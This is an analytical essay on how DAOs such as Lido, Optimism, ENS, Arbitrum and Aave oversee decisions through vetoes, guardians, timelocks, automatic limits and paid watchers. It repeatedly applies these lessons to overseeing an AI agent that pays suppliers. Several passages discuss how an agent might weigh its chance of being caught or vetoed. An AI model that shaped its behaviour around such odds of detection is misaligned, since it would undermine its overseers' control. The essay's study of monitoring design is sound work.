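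Lido later extended ordinary votes from three days to five but left Easy Track motions at 72 hours. Goverland notes that a motion could now finish before an ordinary vote that started earlier. If a committee started a motion on the same day that members began an ordinary vote on the same question, the motion could take effect two days before the vote's result.

### Objections that buy time at Lido

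LDO holders govern Lido, but people who deposit ether have the most to lose from a malicious change to its software. They receive stETH, a token representing their deposit. In June 2025, LDO holders voted on whether to give stETH holders a system for delaying or vetoing decisions, as reported in Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance*. The system is now in operation.

A proposal that LDO holders have approved normally waits three more days before it can take effect. According to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*, stETH holders object by locking their tokens in a contract. Once they have locked 1% of all stETH, no proposal can execute for at least five days. Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance* has the delay grow in proportion as more tokens arrive, up to 45 days at 10%. If *s* is the percentage locked, between 1 and 10, a straight line between those points gives

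delay in days = 5 + 40 × (*s* − 1)/9

At 4%, for example, the delay is about 18 days. Early objectors give others time to hear about the proposal, and anyone who joins them extends the delay. Compound's opponents got no extra time when more than half a million votes arrived in the last half hour.

Objectors who lock less than 10% of stETH can delay a proposal but can't block it on their own. After the delay and a winding-down period of up to three days, anyone has five hours to execute pending proposals, even if more than 1% of stETH is still locked. To prevent that, the objectors have to reach 10% or persuade LDO holders to cancel the proposal. If they have more than 10% when the 45 days end, nothing can execute until they have withdrawn their deposits.

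Lido's *Dual Governance* summarizes two outside teams' tests of these numbers before launch. CollectifDAO simulated individual holders, and the other team used game theory. In the simulation, holders succeeded much less often in triggering a delay once the first threshold rose above 1.5%. Below 0.75%, many more wallets could have taken part in a coordinated attack to block the DAO's decisions. The chosen threshold of 1% lies between those limits. The game theorists concluded that the mechanism works mostly as intended against plainly malicious proposals, but they were not certain it would work when a proposal's consequences are less clear. They also recommended a lower trigger and a longer minimum delay to give holders more time to react.

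Both teams had to make assumptions about how quickly stETH holders would notice a proposal and respond. They tried several speeds, and Lido's analysts acknowledge that no analysis is possible without such an assumption. The results therefore show that the thresholds make sense if enough holders are paying attention, which is uncertain. Some holders would respond slowly even if they noticed, because they would have to retrieve their stETH from an exchange, a custodian or another contract before locking it. Others who spot a malicious proposal early may withdraw their deposits, leaving fewer tokens available for an objection.

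### Optimism's four groups

Optimism, another network built on top of Ethereum, published unusually clear counts of objections. Until August 2025, its delegates voted to approve each software upgrade. Under the rules in Optimism's *Introducing improvements to the Protocol Upgrade process*, an elected board of seven developers reviewed upgrades instead, and four groups then had seven days to veto the board's decision: delegates, operators of related blockchains, application developers and ordinary users. The last three groups made up the Citizens' House.

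No group could veto an upgrade alone. A veto required 17% support in each of two groups, 14% in each of three, or 11% in all four. The percentages referred to everyone eligible, so people who ignored the vote counted in practice as supporters of the upgrade. (If the board rejected an upgrade, the groups could use the same procedure to let it through.)

The results of three early votes appear in the Optimism Foundation's *Maintenance Upgrade* (2025), *Governor Upgrade Proposal* (2025) and *Upgrade 17* (2025).

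| Vote and closing date | Delegates objecting (by votes held) | Users objecting | Application developers objecting | Chain operators objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade 16a, 25 September 2025 | 0.9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Governor upgrade, 12 November 2025 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Upgrade 17, 19 November 2025 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |

None came close to a veto. The 3.4% of users who objected to Upgrade 17 were 34 people, which implies about 1,000 eligible users. Since no developers or chain operators took part, a veto would have needed five times as many users (170) and 28 times as many delegate votes.

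It isn't clear how many of the objections came from people who had studied the upgrade. Upgrade 16a mostly removed code that had never been active on the main network, yet it drew the most opposition from users. Some may have had good reasons, but others may have voted out of habit, overlooking that every vote counted toward a veto, even though the voting page warned people to vote only if they wanted one.

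Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) reports that two protocol upgrades passed under the new process in its first months, and according to Optimism, Upgrade 19 later passed too. Stakeholders have had chances to object to more than these three upgrades. Optimism's forum lists about a dozen proposals for upgrades and maintenance changes from late October 2025 to mid-September 2026, but the list doesn't include results, and the rules changed during that time.

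If a veto did succeed, vetoing the same proposal again would be harder. The Optimism Collective's *Operating Manual v1.0.1* allows a proposer to resubmit a vetoed proposal after a week of discussion, and the thresholds then rise to 23%, 20% and 17%. The aim is to encourage compromise and prevent gridlock. But opposition at Compound shrank with each attempt, so requiring more objectors the second time favors a proposer who persists.

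The four-group arrangement lasted about a year. In 2026, the foundation announced in Optimism's *Governance Update #12* that it would pause the Citizens' House indefinitely, which removed three of the four groups. In July, delegates voted on whether to dissolve the developers' board as well. A maintenance upgrade that month had a one-week veto period with a 20% quorum. That quorum was about 22 times the delegates' highest share of objections in the table.

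### UMA's single objector

UMA provides an oracle, a service that supplies smart contracts with facts about the outside world, such as who won a match. Someone makes a claim and puts down a bond. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can dispute it during a challenge period by putting down a bond too. If nobody does, the contract accepts the claim as true. According to UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, each application chooses the bond and the length of the challenge period.

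A single dispute stops automatic acceptance and sends the question to UMA's token holders, who vote secretly for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. According to UMA, a disputer who turns out to be right receives part of the other side's bond. This reward gives people a reason to watch, and the risk of losing their own bond discourages careless objections. These incentives make a one-objector rule more practical than it was for the 20 overseers, who could object for free.

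UMA's software can also control a DAO's money. OpenZeppelin (2023) audited a contract called the Optimistic Governor, which lets anyone propose a payment that follows rules the DAO has published in ordinary language. If nobody disputes the payment in time, anyone can execute it, but a single dispute deletes the proposal.

UMA reports that 98% of statements in the oracle as a whole go undisputed. More than 80% of the disputes concern timing, such as someone stating a result too early, so fewer than four statements in 1,000 are disputed for another reason. The disputes are good evidence that somebody is watching, which a record with no objections could not provide. But the dispute rate doesn't show how many false statements went undisputed, which we would also need to know.

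### How to read an unused veto

A veto may go unused because it deters harmful proposals, because nothing harmful came up, or because nobody looked. UMA takes the first view and attributes the rarity of its disputes to incentives, as game theory would predict. A participant in *Lido Governance Health* similarly argued that concentrated LDO ownership matters less because stETH holders have "real counter-power". Optimism suggested another explanation when it paused the Citizens' House. It wrote that participation there had been "low and decreasing", perhaps because users now had less to fear from upgrades and could refuse to adopt them.

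All of these explanations are possible, but the organizations had an interest in reading silence as satisfaction. At Optimism, the zero objections from developers and chain operators could equally mean that they were satisfied or that they weren't taking part. Their participation declined, which makes absence more likely in some votes, but we can't tell from this whether anything went wrong.

A long record without vetoes is weak evidence about whether harmful proposals are getting through. Suppose a DAO lets 300 proposals pass by default and nobody vetoes one. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the overseers would stop every harmful one, the chance of seeing no vetoes is 74%. If one in 50 is harmful and the DAO relies on the 20 inattentive overseers, five of whom must object, the chance is 98%. The record is therefore somewhat more likely in the second case, where about six harmful proposals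 have passed, than in the first, where none have.

Other data could help distinguish between the explanations. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of the actions that passed to see whether any should have been stopped. The sample would have to be fairly large. If reviewers checked 50 actions and found nothing wrong, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 actions, that limit would fall to about 1%.

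An organization could check whether anyone looked by logging who opens each notice and how long they spend on it, or by inserting harmless test actions that overseers should refuse. Recording objections that fall short of the threshold also helps. Optimism's counts show that some users and delegates took part, which a record of successful vetoes alone would not have shown. A company with an AI agent can collect this information more easily than a DAO can, because it controls the screen on which its employees read the notices.

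Deterrence is the hardest to establish because it affects proposals that nobody makes. Some evidence would be drafts that proposers withdraw or rewrite after a warning, or a change in what people propose after an organization weakens its veto. Optimism's pause of the Citizens' House is a natural test. If later upgrades treat users worse, the unused veto was probably restraining somebody, although the comparison would be rough because Optimism changed so much else at the same time. A veto can deter an AI agent only if the agent considers the chance of a veto when it chooses what to do.

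Organizations may not wait for such evidence before removing a veto they never use. In a later version of its policy on shared wallets, Lido DAO dropped a seven-day objection period for replacing the people who hold the keys. The stated reason was that internal procedures already covered replacements and that members could still object through an ordinary off-chain vote. That vote may well be enough, but someone has to organize it and enough people have to take part, whereas the objection period only required someone to object.

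## Guardians, automatic limits and the right to leave

Some designs require less of ordinary members. An organization can appoint a few people to act quickly for everyone, build limits into the software, or let members withdraw their money before a decision takes effect.

### What a guardian can do

Guardians differ mainly in their powers. Cancelling stops a proposal waiting in a timelock. Pausing stops part of a running system, such as withdrawals or new loans. A guardian who can upgrade the software can do almost anything, including moving other people's money.

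ENS has a guardian, the Security Council, which can only cancel proposals. ENS nearly lost this guardian in June 2026, when founder Nick Johnson voted down its renewal. He supported renewing the council but objected to the proposed members, according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council Weeks After Founder Blocked* (2026). Members then elected a different council that included Johnson. ENS (2026) reports that the DAO approved the new council's powers in July, days before the old council's authority expired on 24 July. The new term lasts until 16 July 2028.

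Any five of the eight members can cancel a proposal during the two days between its approval and its execution. They can't edit it, replace it or move funds. A charter limits their reasons to things like fraud, bribery, borrowed votes and breaches of the ENS constitution, and rules out ordinary disagreements over budgets. The contract doesn't enforce these limits, so five members could cancel any waiting proposal for any reason.

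Arbitrum's Security Council has much wider powers. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets nine of the council's twelve members install any software upgrade without delay in a security emergency. The council used this power in April 2026, after a thief drained about $293 million of KelpDAO's rsETH token through a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Some of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, were on Arbitrum. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly replaced a core contract with a version that could impersonate the thief's address, moved the ether out of the thief's reach, and restored the original contract. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether.

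One person replying to the announcement praised the council for freezing the funds "within hours", but The Defiant reported that the freeze came days after the theft. Even when the rules allow immediate action, it can still take time because somebody has to trace the money, prepare the transaction and reach nine people.

The formula for the chance of a veto also applies to guardians if *p* is the chance that a given member can be reached and agrees to act.

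| Signatures needed | Success if each member is 90% likely to sign | 80% likely | 50% likely | Absences that block action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 (ENS until July 2026) | 99.96% | 99% | 64% | 5 |
| 5 of 8 (ENS now) | 99.5% | 94% | 36% | 4 |
| 9 of 12 (Arbitrum) | 97% | 79% | 7% | 4 |

These percentages again assume that members' absences are independent. ENS raised its threshold, which made it harder for a few members to abuse their power but easier for a few absences to stop the members from acting. Arbitrum's rule works well only if members can be reached quickly. Arbitrum pays them $5,000 a month in its own token, and *Security Council Members* lists being contactable in an emergency and joining security drills among their duties.

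### Aave's pause

On 4 November 2023, somebody reported a serious vulnerability to Aave, a lending protocol, through its bug bounty program, which rewards people for disclosing flaws. That day, before anyone had exploited the flaw, the Aave Guardian paused the older version of the protocol on Ethereum and froze certain assets in the newer version on three other networks. A freeze stops new deposits and loans, while a pause also stops repayments and withdrawals. After more research, Aave's developers advised the guardian to pause the frozen assets as well, according to *Aave v2/v3 security incident 04/11/2023* (2023).

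The repair went through a governance vote. CryptoSlate's *Aave unpauses V2 and V3 markets after addressing critical security bug* reported that the newer markets reopened on 12 November and the older ones the next day. Containment took less than a day, and the whole episode lasted about nine days.

The nine-day pause carried its own risks. Gauntlet's *Aave v2/v3 Security Incident Risk Analysis* (2023) warned that borrowers could not repay or add collateral during the pause, and that nobody could liquidate their loans (sell the collateral to recover the debt). If prices had fallen sharply, Aave could have ended up with loans worth more than the collateral behind them. Reopening was also risky, because borrowers whose collateral had lost value during the pause might be liquidated before they could add more. hvax.eth, in *[ARFC] Authorizing Use of Grace Sentinel* proposed letting two risk-management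 firms advise on and approve the use of a special tool for the reopening.

Someone with a financial reason to look for bugs, not Aave's guardian, discovered the flaw. The guardian made it very quick to gather enough people and stop the danger in time, which are the last two steps of a veto. At Yuan Finance, guardians had the power to stop an attack but never used it.

### When the repair has to wait

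Compound had no comparable switch in September 2021. On the 29th it executed Proposal 62, which changed how it distributed COMP, its governance token, to users. Holders had approved the proposal by 729,781 votes to none, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). The upgrade contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than Compound owed them. Robert Leshner, founder of the company that built Compound, wrote that there were "no admin controls or community tools" to turn off the distribution and that any change required a seven-day process, as quoted in The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*.

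Within hours, a member submitted Proposal 63 to switch off the rewards temporarily. Voters approved it, but the proposer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that collect COMP for their users. Proposal 64, a fuller repair, passed without opposition and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug.

The wait made the loss larger. Leshner had said users could take at most 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million. But tokens could still flow from Compound's main reserve into the faulty contract, as Tally explained. Another 202,472 COMP, worth about $68 million, moved there while the repair was pending. Four users soon drained $21.5 million of this, according to Forkast. By mid-October users had returned 163,000 COMP, but about 200,000 were still missing, worth roughly $57 to $67 million at the prices quoted during the crisis.

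Compound had adopted the delay partly to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, as Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* points out, but in this case the delay kept faulty code running. It hadn't helped before the upgrade either, because nobody who read the code during the vote and the timelock found the bug in time.

The same delay held up the fix for Moonwell's pricing error, which contributors caught in four minutes. On 15 February 2026 the protocol executed a proposal that had won 99.1% of the vote, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*. One of its settings valued cbETH, a token then worth about $2,200, at $1.12, because it used the token's price in ether and left out the conversion to dollars. Automated traders could then repay about a dollar of a borrower's debt and take a whole cbETH of the borrower's collateral.

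The protocol's risk manager cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing, which stopped people from borrowing more of it cheaply, but liquidations continued while the correction was pending. Rekt gives five days for the vote and timelock together, while CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) describes a vote plus a five-day timelock. Moonwell had almost $1.8 million in bad debt afterward. Separately, about 181 borrowers lost $2.68 million, and MEXC (2026) reports a plan to repay them $310,000 at once and the rest over a year.

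The code's change log listed an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, as a co-author, but we can't tell from this who made the mistake. The human reviewers and the voters also missed it, although they had the right to refuse, had plenty of time to do so, and could see the number, which was wrong by a factor of about 2,000.

The right length for a delay depends on what goes wrong more often. Suppose that once in ten years, voters approve a proposal that hides a theft of the invented lending DAO's $6 million. A two-day timelock gives people a 50% chance of catching it, and a seven-day timelock gives them an 80% chance. The five extra days then save an average of $180,000 a year. But if a faulty upgrade that leaks $200,000 a day gets through once every four years, waiting five more days for each repair costs an average of $250,000 a year. The longer delay is then worth having only if somebody can stop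 a leak without waiting for the timelock to end.

This is a good reason to make approvals slow and stops fast, but fast stops call for some caution. Compound's Proposal 63 would only have switched something off, yet it would still have caused damage.

### Limits that nobody has to watch

Moonwell could have avoided the error with an automatic price limit, which works at any hour and doesn't depend on someone noticing the problem. Rekt points out that the software had no floor or ceiling on prices, so nothing rejected an overnight fall of 99.9%.

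A company can put similar limits on the AI agent that pays its suppliers:

| Limit | Example | When it acts | What it costs honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | No payment above $10,000 | Before the payment | A $12,000 invoice waits for a person |
| Rate limit | At most $20,000 a day in total | Before the payment that would exceed it, but after the earlier ones | Payroll day exceeds the limit |
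| Circuit breaker | All payments stop after ten new recipients in an hour | After the unusual activity has begun | A busy day can look like a theft |
| Expiring permission | The agent loses account access after 30 days unless someone renews it | On a fixed date, whatever the agent has done | Everything stops if nobody remembers |

A cap on single payments does little alone, since an agent can send two hundred payments of $10,000 each. The daily limit is more useful because it puts a ceiling on the total:

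largest loss = daily limit × days until somebody looks

The agent can lose at most $140,000 if employees check once a week, and $600,000 if they check once a month. The possible loss grows steadily with the time between checks, whereas without a limit the first payment they overlook could empty the account. Limits work less well for harm that can't be capped at an amount, such as leaking a trade secret, which takes only one email.

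After a circuit breaker trips, a person has to switch the system back on, and that person may stop taking the alarms seriously. Suppose theft occurs on one day in 1,000, and the breaker trips on 95% of those days but also on 1% of other days. About 91% of its trips will be false alarms. After a few, the employee in charge may reset the breaker without checking, in which case it would only delay a real theft.

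A badly set limit can itself cause harm. Aave's CAPO software caps how fast the prices it uses for certain tokens can rise, to protect against price manipulation. In March 2026, a mismatch in CAPO's settings put the price of wstETH, a token that represents deposited ether, 2.85% too low. That caused about $26 million in liquidations (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). Such a small error matters to people who borrow close to the limit. If Aave liquidates a loan once it exceeds 95% of the collateral's value, someone with $100 of collateral can safely owe $93. But if the collateral is priced 2.85% too low, at $97.15, the limit falls to $92.29 and the loan can be liquidated.

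Stop by default can also apply to power itself, through permissions that expire. The proposal that created the ENS council, by alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, gave it a two-year term so that central control would not become permanent. After two years, anyone can call a function that removes the council's power. Only a DAO vote can extend the renewed contract.

But once a guardian's power lapses, the guardian can no longer stop a theft that wins a vote. One large holder's vote in June left ENS about a month to find a replacement or go without protection. Expiry is safest for permissions whose loss would hurt nobody. A company that forgets to renew its AI agent's access to the bank account will pay its suppliers late, but if it forgets to renew the overseers' power to stop the agent, the agent will keep running and they won't be able to stop it.

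### Leaving with your share

Members who can't stop a decision may be able to leave before it takes effect. MolochDAO, which started in 2019 to fund work on Ethereum, made this its main protection for minorities, and many later DAOs copied its design. Members can "ragequit" by destroying their shares in exchange for a proportional part of the treasury. After a proposal passes, anyone who did not vote for it has a grace period, a week in the original version, to leave before the DAO pays.

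Leaving requires no veto threshold, and one person can do it alone, but that person has to be paying attention. When attentive members leave, their share of the loss falls on those who didn't notice the problem. If a club with 100 equal members and $1 million votes to pay $400,000 to a fraudulent firm and nobody leaves, each member loses $4,000. If ten members notice and leave with $10,000 each, they lose nothing, and the other 90 lose about $4,444 each.

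If 61 members left, only $390,000 would remain and the payment could not go through. A large enough exit therefore works as a veto, but only if most of the club notices within a week, which is harder to meet than most of the veto thresholds in the last section.

Nouns, a DAO that auctions one collectible token a day, added a collective right to leave in 2023. If the holders of 20% of its tokens wanted to leave, they could take their share of the treasury to a new DAO, and the others had a week to join them. In September the owners of more than half of the tokens left with about $27 million. Many of them then cashed out of the new DAO. Some had bought their tokens for less than the share of the treasury that came with them, so they were seeking a profit rather than objecting to anything Nouns had decided. The right to leave protected unhappy members, but it also cost the original DAO over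 half its money without any theft.

Members leaving ENS could in principle take a share of its treasury, because ether is easy to divide. They couldn't take a share of the registry that records who owns each name, because a registry is only useful whole. Most of what an AI agent can damage is more like the registry. An employee can't withdraw a share of a customer database before an agent deletes it, and if the agent publishes customers' private details, those customers have nothing to withdraw.

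Arbitrum delays software changes after holders approve them so that, according to its constitution, users who object can withdraw their funds first. The delay lasts eight days, plus the time it takes to pass a message to Ethereum, plus three more days. Emergency actions by the Security Council skip all of these waits, so users get no time to leave before they take effect, even though only nine people need to approve them.

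### Whether guardians bring back central control

Critics say guardians return power to a small group, which DAOs set out to avoid. Arbitrum's freeze is a good example. Replying to the announcement, Robby Greenfield, who supported the freeze, wrote that the council's power was "effectively unlimited" and that the function the council had used to impersonate one address could impersonate any other. Other supporters asked for published criteria.

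Members who elect a guardian do not consent to everything it does. In *Aave v2/v3 security incident 04/11/2023*, someone argued that the guardian never acts against the will of Aave's governance, because governance elected it and gave it a mandate. That reasoning would excuse anything an elected guardian did.

A narrow scope is a better answer. Five dishonest members of the ENS council could block good proposals, but they couldn't steal anything. They could also cancel a proposal to dismiss them, which is a good argument for an expiry date that takes effect without a proposal. Arbitrum relies more on the wording of its constitution, which reserves emergency powers for a "true security emergency" such as a flaw that could significantly compromise one of its chains. The April theft exploited a bridge for another project's token, so it isn't clear that the theft qualified. The council then intervened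 again and recovered about $30 million linked to a hack of the exchange Binance, according to *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026).

It also helps if the guardian's decision is temporary. In both Arbitrum cases the council froze the money and left its release to token holders. In December 2026 the vote on the Binance funds passed its quorum, with 160.6 million tokens in favor against a threshold of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). This division of work seems sensible, because a quick freeze can stop a thief from moving the money while token holders vote slowly on its release. But frozen money can attract other claimants. In May, people with court judgments against North Korea and Iran served a restraining notice over the KelpDAO ether, and a court had to allow the holders' vote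 to go ahead.

Guardians also leave a public record. Everyone could see what Arbitrum's council did to the contract, and the constitution requires a full report explaining why. But the report comes afterward, so it can only deter members who expect to face consequences.

Those consequences are weaker than they look. Each Arbitrum council member has to win an election every two years. Nine council members can remove one sooner. Token holders can too, but holders of at least 10% of all votable tokens must vote for removal or abstain, and five-sixths of the votes must be for removal. December's quorum of 150 million was the constitution's minimum for its most important votes, which applies only when no more than 300 million tokens are delegated. Even if only four billion of the ten billion tokens Arbitrum originally issued count as votable, removal by token holders would require 400 million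 votes, including abstentions, which is more than all the delegated votes.

Abolishing the council is easier, requiring only a simple majority and the ordinary quorum, which holders have just shown they can reach. But the process takes at least five weeks, during which the council can still change the software immediately with the same nine signatures.

ENS shows that power may be at least as concentrated without a guardian. The Defiant estimates that Johnson controls about half of all delegated ENS votes, so he may be able to decide an ordinary vote alone. He also wrote the proposal that activated the new council, which critics saw as further evidence that one person was steering the DAO. But on the council he has only one of eight signatures and needs four other members to agree before he can cancel anything.

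## Paying, testing and automating the watchers

An organization can make it more likely that somebody notices a problem in time by paying people to watch, testing whether they are watching, or giving the job to software.

The incentives are easiest to see in optimistic rollups, the type of network that Arbitrum and Optimism run. An operator processes transactions away from Ethereum and posts a short summary of the result. Ethereum accepts the summary unless a validator, a registered checker, proves it wrong during a challenge period. One honest validator can stop a fraud, but only by redoing the operator's computation, which costs money and finds nothing if the operator is honest. Landis (2023) calls this the "verifier's dilemma" in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*. Validators earn nothing from checking when nobody cheats, but if they stop checking, an operator can profit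 from fraud.

### Why some cheating remains

Suppose the operator can steal $100,000 in any round but loses a $300,000 deposit if it steals in a round the validator checks. Each check costs the validator $10 and earns it a $1,000 reward if it uncovers a fraud. The stolen money belongs to users, so a successful theft costs the validator nothing. Economists call this an inspection game.

| | Validator checks | Validator doesn't check |
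|---|---|---|
| Operator is honest | Operator $0, validator −$10 | Both $0 |
| Operator cheats | Operator −$300,000, validator +$990 | Operator +$100,000, validator $0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the validator always checks, the operator stays honest, and the validator might as well save the $10. If the validator never checks, the operator steals. In equilibrium both act unpredictably, at rates that leave the other side indifferent. If the operator cheats with probability *x* and the validator checks with probability *y*, then

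*x* × $1,000 = $10, so *x* = 1%

(1 − *y*) × $100,000 = *y* × $300,000, so *y* = 25%

The validator misses three quarters of the frauds, so 0.75% of rounds end in a successful theft.

Tripling the operator's deposit to $900,000 slightly increases successful thefts, to 0.9% of rounds. The operator still cheats in 1% of rounds, because that is the rate at which the validator breaks even on checking, but the validator now checks only 10% of the time. Raising the validator's reward to $10,000 works much better, cutting cheating to 0.1% of rounds. At UMA the reward comes out of the loser's bond, so a larger bond raises both the penalty and the reward.

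An AI agent fits this game only if it adjusts its behavior to the chance of getting caught. If it instead makes one harmful payment in 200 by mistake, each check earns $5 on average and costs $10, so nobody would check and the mistakes would continue at the same rate.

### Attention challenges

Ed Felten, a computer scientist who co-founded the company behind Arbitrum, proposed a way to make checking worthwhile even when nobody cheats. Validators put down a deposit and must answer unpredictable "attention challenges" or lose money. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyze the incentives in theory, and Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, works out a detailed protocol:

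1. The operator posts its summary, a short code called a hash. Anyone can compute this hash by combining two others, but the operator doesn't publish those two.
2. A smart contract uses the hash and other blockchain data to decide at random whether to hold a test, and which validator to test.
3. The chosen validator has a limited time to submit the two missing hashes. A validator that has processed the transactions already has them, while one that has seen only the summary can't work them out.
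4. The contract combines the two hashes and compares the result with the summary. If they match, the validator passes. A validator that doesn't answer loses part of its deposit. A wrong answer means that either the validator or the operator has made a mistake, so the contract opens a dispute to find out which.

Suppose the contract tests one of ten validators, chosen at random, in 1% of rounds. Each validator then has a one-in-1,000 chance of being tested in any round, so with a $1,000 fine, one that never checks loses an average of $1 a round. Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than that, however honest the operator is. With 100 validators, the average loss falls to ten cents, so the fines or the number of tests would have to rise to keep the same incentive. In Lee's own model, fines under $1,000 and tests in under 1% of rounds can be enough to keep every validator attentive and the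 operator honest.

Ten registered validators may all rely on one computer, so all ten could pass their tests by copying from it. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) points out that the benefit of extra watchers grows with the number of independently run machines rather than the number of registered identities.

A company could adapt the idea by occasionally asking an employee a question that only someone who had read the agent's latest notice could answer, such as which supplier had changed its bank details. A correct answer would show that somebody had read the notice, but not that the employee could recognize a fraud. A validator can judge a rollup's result by redoing the computation, because the result is either correct or incorrect, but an employee who confirms that a payment matches its invoice still has to judge whether the payment is a good idea.

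### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports also test judgment, using X-ray systems that project stored images of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener raises an alarm. The screener learns immediately whether the threat was a test. The tests also counter people's known tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9% of bags. The researchers checked whether the scores reflected real skill by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found 79% of those items. A score one standard deviation higher on the planted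 images was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%.

The planted images are therefore a useful measure of how well screeners detect real items, but they overstate it, because screeners found more of the planted images than of the real items. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, and the data can't show whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the images before.

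The difficulty of the test mattered more than the differences between screeners. By the study's estimates, someone who finds 90% of the items in the simplest covert tests would find only about 52% in the most complex. An organization that plants easy fakes will get high scores but learn little about how well its screeners find harder ones.

Grading one person also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 planted images per screener for scores consistent enough to compare groups, and more for decisions about individuals. Screeners at this airport saw an average of 345 planted images every six months. An employee who receives two fake payments a month would need over four years to receive 100.

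Planted tests can contain only threats someone has already thought of. A company can plant duplicate invoices and changed account numbers, but an employee who catches all of them may still approve a new kind of fraud. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping covert tests as well, partly because a screener who hears that a bag contains no test image may assume it contains no threat.

Lido pays its delegates from a quarterly pool of $75,000. It once held a test vote that decided nothing and didn't count toward their assessment. One delegate, cp0x, voted anyway, and the program recorded this as a sign of attentiveness, according to *Establish a Public Delegate Platform and Delegate Incentivization Program*. This shows that cp0x noticed the vote, but because the test had no wrong answer, a delegate who votes on everything without reading it would have seemed just as attentive.

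### What delegate pay buys

Delegates usually risk little of their own money, so paying them is an obvious remedy. Madhwal and colleagues warn that a badly designed payment program may reward easily measured activity rather than independent judgment.

*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) shows why this is hard to avoid. In its model, delegates care only about their pay and how much effort they spend, and effort makes them more likely to judge a proposal correctly. If their pay doesn't depend on how they vote, they have no reason to vote either with or against their own judgment.

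Beccuti and Schneider instead propose paying only the winning side, provided that it includes most of the delegates. A delegate who expects the others to vote honestly then has a reason to do the same, since honest delegates will tend to agree. But the delegates may also all settle on voting the same way regardless of what they find. A delegate who is the only one to spot a disguised theft would lose money by voting against it. And if the others would vote yes regardless, their votes contain no information about the proposal, so no payment based on votes can reward a delegate for being right.

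A fixed budget also works badly when many delegates share it. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, and a budget split among three delegates pays for enough effort to make each 80% accurate. Their majority is right about 90% of the time. If nine delegates share the same budget, each is 60% accurate and the majority is right 73% of the time. With 99 delegates, the majority is right only 57% of the time. The calculation assumes that delegates put in equal effort and work only for pay, but it is a good argument for paying a few people well.

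Arbitrum has one of the longer records of paying delegates. Its *DIP v1.7 Final Report* covers May to October 2025, when the program paid out a total of $402,080, to about 26 delegates a month. Large delegates in the program took part in 99% of votes during the last three months. Across Arbitrum, fewer people voted on the average binding proposal in the first ten months of 2025 than in 2024, but they voted with more tokens. The average number of votes cast fell from 7,875 to 3,658, while the average number of tokens used rose from 166 million to 211 million.

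The program's managers think the link between pay and the recovery in voting is "already evident". But they had no unpaid comparison group, and the number of binding proposals had fallen by more than half, so delegates had less to read. An earlier report, *From Engagement to Rewards*, found that paid delegates' participation rose by 12 to 13% compared with the three months before the program, but it also had no unpaid comparison group.

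Arbitrum's next program also asked delegates to publish their reasons within five days. In May 2026 its administrator stopped disqualifying those who didn't, according to OpCo's *RAD Bi-annual Transparency Report* (2026). In July, delegates gave timely reasons for 70 of their 117 votes, and delegates who gave none could still be paid, as *Rewarding Active Delegates* (2026) explains. Others can at least question published reasons, although a language model can write plausible ones in seconds.

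Optimism gave tokens worth nearly $28 million to more than 300,000 users. *Inside a Government Where People Are Paid to Vote* (Kiger, 2023) reports that political scientists Andrew Hall and Eliza Oak found that this raised participation, particularly among small holders. But Hall said Optimism had so far mainly rewarded delegating, so it was largely paying people to have someone else review the proposals.

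A pilot at ENS had less effect. It paid 5,000 ENS tokens a month for July and August 2026 to delegates and the holders who had chosen them. The amount of delegated tokens rose by 0.7% in July and not at all in August, according to the forum thread *Delegation Increase Incentives System*. Active delegates' voting power rose by 13% and then 6%, but only with Nick Johnson excluded. A single delegation to him made up 69% of all active delegates' voting power at the end of July. When he missed too many votes to count as active, the program's growth measure for August fell to −71%.

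Pay probably raises participation. None of these programs measured whether paid delegates catch harmful proposals more often, though they could have tested this by planting flawed drafts in the non-binding stage.

### A personal agent that votes

Buterin proposed personal AI agents that would learn their owners' preferences, vote on routine matters by themselves, and refer important ones to their owners.

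The main attraction of AI readers is their low cost. But in the earlier example of a holder with 1,000 tokens, if one proposal in 50 is harmful, reading a proposal before an ordinary vote is worth an average of only 0.4 cents to that holder, less than the cost of an agent that reads it for one cent. If a single objection can block a proposal, reading is worth up to $4, far more than the same agent costs. Cheap AI readers would therefore add more to a veto with a low threshold than to a mass vote.

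BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects that the AI would interpret people's values instead of letting people express them. BeTrueCore is promoting a rival voting system. Human delegates also already interpret what their supporters want. But the objection has some merit when a new question isn't covered by the owner's past choices.

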